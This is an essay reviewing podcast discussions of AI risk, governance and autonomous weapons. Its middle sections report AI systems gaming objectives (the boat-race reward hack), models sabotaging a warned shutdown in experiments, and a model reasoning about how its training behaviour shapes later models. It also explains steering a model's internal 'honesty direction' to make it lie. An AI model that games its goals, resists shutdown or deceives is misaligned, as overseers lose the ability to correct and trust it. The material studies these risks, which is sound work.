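His more unusual complaint about organisations was that many safety teams in fact work on making models more capable. Abilities in different subjects rise together, so an improvement that sounds useful for safety will probably make a model better at everything else. He wanted researchers to show by experiment that their work did not raise general capabilities, and gave "unlearning", the removal of specific dangerous knowledge, as a good example. He criticised OpenAI's plan to build a superhuman alignment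 researcher because such a system could do other research just as well.

Hendrycks also said that the decision to release a model may be up to one person, because boards often have only the "blunt" power to fire the chief executive. He was talking about OpenAI, among others, and its board used that power two weeks after the episode came out.

### Layers of defence

Hendrycks wanted to combine several imperfect defences rather than wait for what he called "airtight" solutions. He described the Swiss cheese model, in which every defence has holes but several together let little through. To stop people from getting help with a biological weapon, a company could remove virology from its model's training data, then filter both requests and answers. If it let customers train the model further, it could screen their data and run an unlearning step before handing the model back.

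As a hypothetical example, if five defences each stopped 80% of attempts and failed independently, only 0.2<sup>5</sup> of attempts, or about one in 3,000, would get past all five. But a trick that gets past one defence may well get past the next, and an attacker can keep trying. Hendrycks himself called the model somewhat outdated and said that it misses some of what happens in real accidents.

He also worried that models could learn the wrong goal. In an OpenAI experiment, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned that it could score more by repeatedly crashing, catching fire and collecting speed boosts than by going round the track. Language models understand human wishes far better than that system did, but that doesn't guarantee they will act on them. Hendrycks compared a deceptive model to a psychopath, who can predict other people's feelings without caring about them.

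### Reading a model's internal states

*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper Hendrycks co-wrote, describes a way to look for such deception. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers treat a concept such as honesty as a direction in the space of these numbers. To find it, they give the model pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for lies, and look for a consistent difference in the numbers that result.

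If *h* is the model's internal state and *v* is the honesty direction, the size of *h* along *v* indicates how honest the model is being. Adding *av* to *h*, where *a* is a number the researchers choose, pushes the model towards honesty if *a* is positive and away from it if *a* is negative. In the podcast interview, Hendrycks said that moving a model's state along a similar direction for truth could make it produce incorrect text.

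Mechanistic interpretability usually starts from single neurons and the connections between them. Hendrycks thought this would take too long, and compared it to studying a Go program's machine code instead of its strategy. He expected his own method to work better on larger models, because small ones like GPT-2 have less coherent internal concepts. But he said the lie detectors needed much more work and warned against "premature celebration".

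Three years later, that caution still seems right. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers have found it difficult to get a complete account of a model's mechanisms. They have had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on these tools, but they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. That is enough for Hendrycks, who only needs another layer of defence. It is a bigger problem for Omohundro, because one of his two routes to verified code depends on thoroughly reverse-engineering networks.

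### McKee's case to the public

McKee's book, *Uncontrollable*, is for readers with no background in AI. It too is linked to FLI, since its front cover has praise from Tegmark, according to London Futurists.

In Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), McKee said that many people dismiss the danger because they cannot picture it. He gave the example of *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, which came out in late 2019 and did not mention a pandemic. AI is even harder to picture because it has no single physical form and improves faster than people can easily grasp. His FLI episode also had a chapter on a separate argument, about how fast AI systems think rather than how fast they improve.

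McKee admitted that a detailed disaster story is likely to be wrong, while a vague one convinces nobody. As a compromise, he used a comparison with chess. He would lose to the best chess program, but he could not say which moves would beat him. The comparison explains why we might be unable to predict how a superintelligence would defeat us, but it doesn't show that one would try to, so the argument also needs an account of AI goals.

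On Clearer Thinking, McKee gave the example of someone who is short of time before a party and stuffs the mess into a cupboard, so that the room looks clean but isn't. AI systems also find ways to score well on a measure without achieving its purpose, as the boat did in Hendrycks's example.

The Future of Life Institute's show notes mention a "virus analogy" for AI goals but don't explain it or name any of the guest's safety proposals. The point of the analogy may be that a virus does harm without wanting anything, though this is a guess.

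### Would an AI resist being switched off?

Another chapter of McKee's episode covers whether AIs will seek self-preservation. Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* makes the classic argument that they will. Nearly any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, since it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off. Hendrycks gave Docker the standard example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and so has an incentive to protect itself.

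Hendrycks did not think this incentive would inevitably lead to a takeover. Being a billionaire would help him with many things, he said, but that does not make it rational for him to try to become one. A system may also want enough power to protect itself without wanting to dominate others, and training can weaken the tendency. He was more worried about AI agents with nobody to protect them, such as ones criminals had released, because they would have to protect themselves.

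Later experiments support the claim in a limited form. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when instructed to allow it. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Like the coffee robot, the models had a task to finish, so the result isn't evidence that they valued survival for its own sake.

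Apollo Research (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its behaviour in training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Anthropic reported one similar episode in Claude Mythos 5.2 but no wider self-preservation, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Self-preservation therefore seems to arise in some models in certain situations. This is closer to Hendrycks's view than to the idea of a universal drive, but it is still a problem for anyone who plans to rely on an off switch.

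### Proof now, or corrections later

All three men wanted people to prepare before anyone could say exactly how an advanced AI would go wrong. Omohundro and Hendrycks agreed that aligning one model isn't enough, because other people will build or steal different ones. Both wanted safeguards in laboratories, data centres and other places where an AI could do damage.

Guests disagreed about how much failure humanity can survive. Hendrycks expected AI to improve gradually enough for people to correct some mistakes, though not many, and said that no eight-page piece of mathematics would settle the matter. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that a hostile AGI will find and exploit any weakness. McKee told Clearer Thinking that everyone was guessing when such systems would arrive, but that doing nothing was also a choice.

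The disagreement has practical consequences for open models. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the leak of a Meta language model as a reason to build hardware that won't run unproven code. Hendrycks thought that Meta's deliberate release of a later model, Llama 2, had done more good than harm, because researchers could study it and defenders could prepare for something worse. He was less sure about models trained with more than ten times as much computation.

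## What did guests say about AI's effect on governments and war?

Samuel Hammond doubted that governments would still be strong enough to deal with a superintelligence when one arrived. He expected that within the decade AI would be able to learn almost any human task, while senators were asking how it would affect music royalties. Nathan Labenz reposted the interview on his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, on 30 December 2023, and the transcript is in *AGI and Institutional Disruption*.

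### Transaction costs

Hammond bases his argument on transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms and checking that they do what they agreed to. The economist Ronald Coase used them to explain why companies exist. If outside contractors are hard to monitor, a business may do better to hire employees and manage them.

Hammond applied the same reasoning to governments. Docker said that a company building a highway might have to negotiate with 500 landowners, whereas a government can take the land. If a new technology makes such negotiations easier or harder, Hammond argued, institutions will change too.

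He thought AI would make them much lower. An AI agent that follows instructions around the clock and never steals needs little supervision. Monitoring people gets cheaper as well. YouTube users say "unalived" instead of "murdered" to get past keyword filters, but a language model can recognize the meaning.

His main example was the taxi. A passenger can't judge a stranger's driving before getting into the car, so cities licensed drivers, examined them and granted legal monopolies. Uber's app finds a driver, sets the fare and collects ratings from both sides, which reduces the work of searching, bargaining and monitoring. Within about five years, people went from thinking it was crazy to ride with a stranger to doing it routinely.

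Hammond thought private firms could take over food inspection in the same way. A government inspector may visit a business once every few years. A private firm could install cameras that raise an alarm whenever someone sneezes on the conveyor belt, and sell a seal of approval that customers trust more than the government's.

But governments still regulate taxi services. California began licensing ride-hailing companies in 2013, so the state supervises Uber, which supervises the drivers. Easier monitoring may change what a government does without weakening it.

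### The "techno-feudalist" timeline

Hammond expected AI to make the Chinese government stronger. He predicted decline for Western democracies, where constitutions limit surveillance and officials have to follow slow procedures. Private companies such as Facebook can police speech in ways that would be illegal for the state, and a comedy club can take your phone at the door. He thought that as AI made spying and fraud easier, people would spend more of their lives inside private systems that offered protection.

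Docker objected that people would still have a choice, since anyone who dislikes Walmart's rules can go to Target. Hammond agreed that this was the best defence of the private model. He said Uber ratings are a kind of social credit score, but people accept them because a banned passenger can try Lyft. He was less comfortable with how well AI might sort people by risk. One-star passengers could end up with one-star drivers, and people with perfect records could move into communities of their own.

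He called the result "techno-feudalist" and gave it a timeline:

| Period | What Hammond expected |
|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | Website owners restrict access to protect their data and keep out bots; attackers use AI-based malware against old computer systems |
| 2028–2031 | AI at about human level turns out to be easier to align than many people feared |
| 2036–2039 | General-purpose models transform robotics, as they did language processing |
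| 2040s | Private cities and gated communities do much of the work of government, and one of them may switch on a superintelligence |

He was partly joking about the last stage, and he didn't think the future had to be grim. Private airports can be better than public ones, and competition between small states may have helped produce the Renaissance. But dozens of rival jurisdictions would struggle to agree on anything, including limits on superintelligence.

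Hammond relied heavily on history. In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he predicted that the spread of powerful AI would be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which he blamed for civil wars. He told Docker that press licensing in England collapsed around 1634, about five years before the English Civil War. It actually collapsed in 1641, when king and Parliament were already in open conflict, and war broke out the next year. The political crisis had freed the printers, so printing was a weaker cause of the war than his version suggests.

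### An "Apollo Project" for AI safety

Hammond's remedy was for governments to adopt AI as fast as the companies they regulate. A friend of his at the Federal Trade Commission was going through 40,000 emails from a drug company's chief executive by hand, while Hammond expected the executive's lawyers to use AI. He admired Estonia, where registering a birth later leads to automatic enrolment in school. He conceded that Estonia started almost from scratch after the Soviet Union broke up, while the American tax authority still runs software from the Kennedy years.

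He also wanted a large public research project, which he had called a "Manhattan Project" in *Politico*. Docker suggested that "Apollo" sounded more benign, and the chapter list for the Future of Life Institute's *Samuel Hammond on AGI and Institutional Disruption* uses that name. The leading AI companies would keep selling their own products but do their most dangerous research together in secure data centres, with the Defense Department involved. This would let them share work on alignment and slow their race without breaking antitrust law.

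Some of the research would be deliberately risky. Researchers might make a model more deceptive, put it in a simulated world and see whether it tried to escape. Docker said it would be a tragic irony if such an experiment destroyed humanity. Hammond replied that software is easier to contain than a virus, which can leave a laboratory on someone's shoes, and that companies were already doing similar work in the open. His comparison leaves out that the model, unlike a virus, might try to escape, which is what the experiment is meant to test.

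Hammond also argued that only governments could afford to build systems far ahead of their time. The Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in today's money. Microsoft alone has since announced plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year, so the case for a public project now depends more on security and cooperation than on money. Brakel wanted several governments to share control of any such project and was wary of relying on "one state or sort of one president".

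### The opposite fear

Many people worry that AI will concentrate power too much. *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (Cohen, 2025) describes critics who think digital technologies strengthen the state by making it easier to track, sort and censor people. Hammond pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both planned for the possibility that AGI would give them runaway market power.

Hammond has since given the two fears more equal weight. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns of both a "despotic Leviathan", a state that uses AI for surveillance and control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with AGI. In a later interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Hammond still thought that falling transaction costs could push people towards private alternatives to government. But he also discussed what would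 happen if governments could enforce existing laws almost perfectly, which would make them stronger.

So far the American government has not given way to private companies in the way he feared. Congress has been slow to pass AI laws, as he would have predicted, but the Trump administration still made Anthropic suspend access to one of its models.

### Three imagined societies

The three "Imagine A World" episodes from October also covered who might hold power and whether people would still agree on what was true. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented the ideas in these episodes for discussion and did not endorse them.

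Michael Vassar's episode, "Hall of Mirrors", is closest to Hammond's forecast. In it, AGI exists but has little practical effect, while narrower AI systems improve medicine and split society into media bubbles whose members cannot agree on basic facts. Inequality persists, but many people are happy in their bubbles. In "Computing Counsel", with Mark L, a contest between advertisers and ad-blocking software destroys today's internet, but people gain AI advisers that serve their interests and help them make better decisions. "AI for the People", with Chi Rainer Bornfree, supposes that humans can talk with animals, raising the question of whether animals should have a say in how people treat them.

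### What makes a weapon autonomous

Brakel expected autonomous weapons to shift military power toward smaller states and armed groups. Large states have had an advantage because few others can afford advanced fighter jets and tanks, but an autonomous weapon may be a cheap commercial drone with software that anyone can copy.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on autonomous weapons and has run a pledge against lethal ones, according to its *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. Frank Sauer, a guest on the podcast, was sympathetic to that campaign. He is a leading member of a group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to ICRC's *Frank Sauer*, though he also advises on a European combat aircraft programme. His interview has no published transcript, so this account uses his other work to cover the topics listed in FLI's *Frank Sauer on Autonomous Weapon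 Systems* (2023).

In an attack, soldiers find a target, fix its position, track it, select it and fire. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) calls a weapon autonomous if it completes all these steps without human intervention. Such weapons already exist. Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then attacks the source. For decades, ships have had guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles without modern AI. Machine vision now lets armies use autonomy against many more kinds of target.

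This makes the weapons hard to define in a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside how much a weapon depends on its operator. Sauer preferred a general duty to keep "meaningful human control", which would mean different things in different places. On the open sea, a frigate's crew can let the ship defend itself against missiles for a short time and still be in control. A tank crew in a city would have to approve every shot.

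### The military case, and what can go wrong

Brakel and Sauer thought the main attraction of autonomous weapons was speed, because a weapon that waits for a remote operator will lose to one that doesn't. Autonomous weapons also need no radio link for an enemy to jam, and one person can direct hundreds of them. Docker added that soldiers need food and sleep, and that their deaths turn the public against a war. Sauer acknowledged supporters' moral argument that machines do not panic or take revenge, and might one day distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do.

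Autonomous weapons can help both attackers and defenders. A swarm of them may overwhelm the other side's guns, but automatic guns protect soldiers from missiles. The danger is that each side has a reason to strike first if both have weapons that react instantly.

Defences against drones can be as simple as fishnets and poles welded onto tanks, according to Web Directions' summary of an interview with a Ukrainian drone maker. According to the same interview, Ukraine's production is four million small piloted drones in a year, or about 11,000 a day. An army cannot afford to fire an expensive missile at each one at that rate.

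Machine vision can also fail in ways people don't expect. Docker suggested that an enemy could paint patterns like the one in Sauer's car example on a country's infrastructure, so that the country's own weapons would attack it. Sauer told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, that image recognition can spot cats better than people can but will "fail spectacularly" on inputs its designers have not prepared it for.

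People may trust the machines anyway, as covered in another chapter. In the 2026 war with Iran, AI helped American forces strike "at unprecedented speed and scale", according to an interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment, who also asked whether the systems "work at all". The faster a machine suggests targets, the less time people have to check each one, so requiring a human to make the final decision may not prevent mistakes.

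### Brakel's three concerns

Brakel's first concern was ethical. He retold a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to 80,000 Hours. In Afghanistan, the Taliban sent a girl of about six to scout Scharre's position. Brakel said the laws of war made her a combatant, so a machine that followed them would have shot her. Scharre felt that shooting her would be wrong.

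He also worried about accountability. A soldier might press one button to release 10,000 drones, some of which then kill people who are surrendering. It is unclear whether a court could hold the soldier responsible for each death, or blame a commander for an attack by a submarine that set out months earlier.

Brakel worried most about accidental war. In the Taiwan Strait, an American or Chinese weapon might mistake a ray of sunlight for an attack and fire back. Both sides could lose so much within seconds that their leaders would feel forced to keep fighting. He thought supporters of these weapons tend to forget that the enemy will have them too. An American soldier who fought ISIS may reasonably want a machine to take the risks, but an opponent with similar machines creates a different danger.

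### A treaty without the great powers

Sauer thought autonomy was much harder to give up than landmines or blinding lasers. Armies could partly replace landmines with other weapons, and blinding lasers were a niche weapon they could give up with little military loss. Brakel still thought a treaty would be useful even if the United States, Russia and China refused to sign. Countries such as Turkey export autonomous weapons, and their customers' neighbours have an interest in where those weapons go. A treaty could also give the United States and China terms they could adopt in a private agreement. He pointed out that the United States never joined the landmine treaty but had said it would not use landmines outside the Korean Peninsula.

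That comparison has become less encouraging. President Trump loosened the American policy on landmines in 2020, though Biden later restored it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. The norm influenced countries outside the treaty, but it had the least influence on governments that felt most threatened.

Brakel also saw a near-global consensus in a recent UN vote, which he remembered as more than 160 in favour and about six against. A committee of the General Assembly had voted 164 to 5, with eight abstentions, on 1 November 2023, the day before he spoke. The full Assembly approved the resolution that December by 152 to 4. But the resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report, so a country could vote for it without supporting a ban. The United States voted for it,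 Russia voted against it and China abstained.

The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had asked for a treaty by 2026. Austria was still pressing for that date in May 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Pre 10* (2025). But on 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed only to begin drafting rules, according to The Science Diplomat (2026).

The Geneva talks also work by consensus, so they can't easily produce the treaty Brakel described, which most countries would sign without the great powers. Supporters of the landmine treaty avoided this problem by negotiating elsewhere. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025) finds that Geneva is still the main forum but that others are becoming more important. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, some governments would accept a non-binding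 text as a first step because it could still affect how countries behave.

National rules may come sooner. In 2023 Sauer complained that Germany, unlike the United States and France, had no official policy on autonomous weapons. In July 2026 he welcomed new German rules in two articles, one titled "Bye bye, human in the loop" (as translated in his *List of Publications*). A "human in the loop" is a person who must approve each attack. The German defence ministry was moving away from that requirement, according to Table.Media's *Security.Table*. Sauer's approval is consistent with his earlier views, since he had never thought a frigate's crew should have to approve every shot at an incoming missile.
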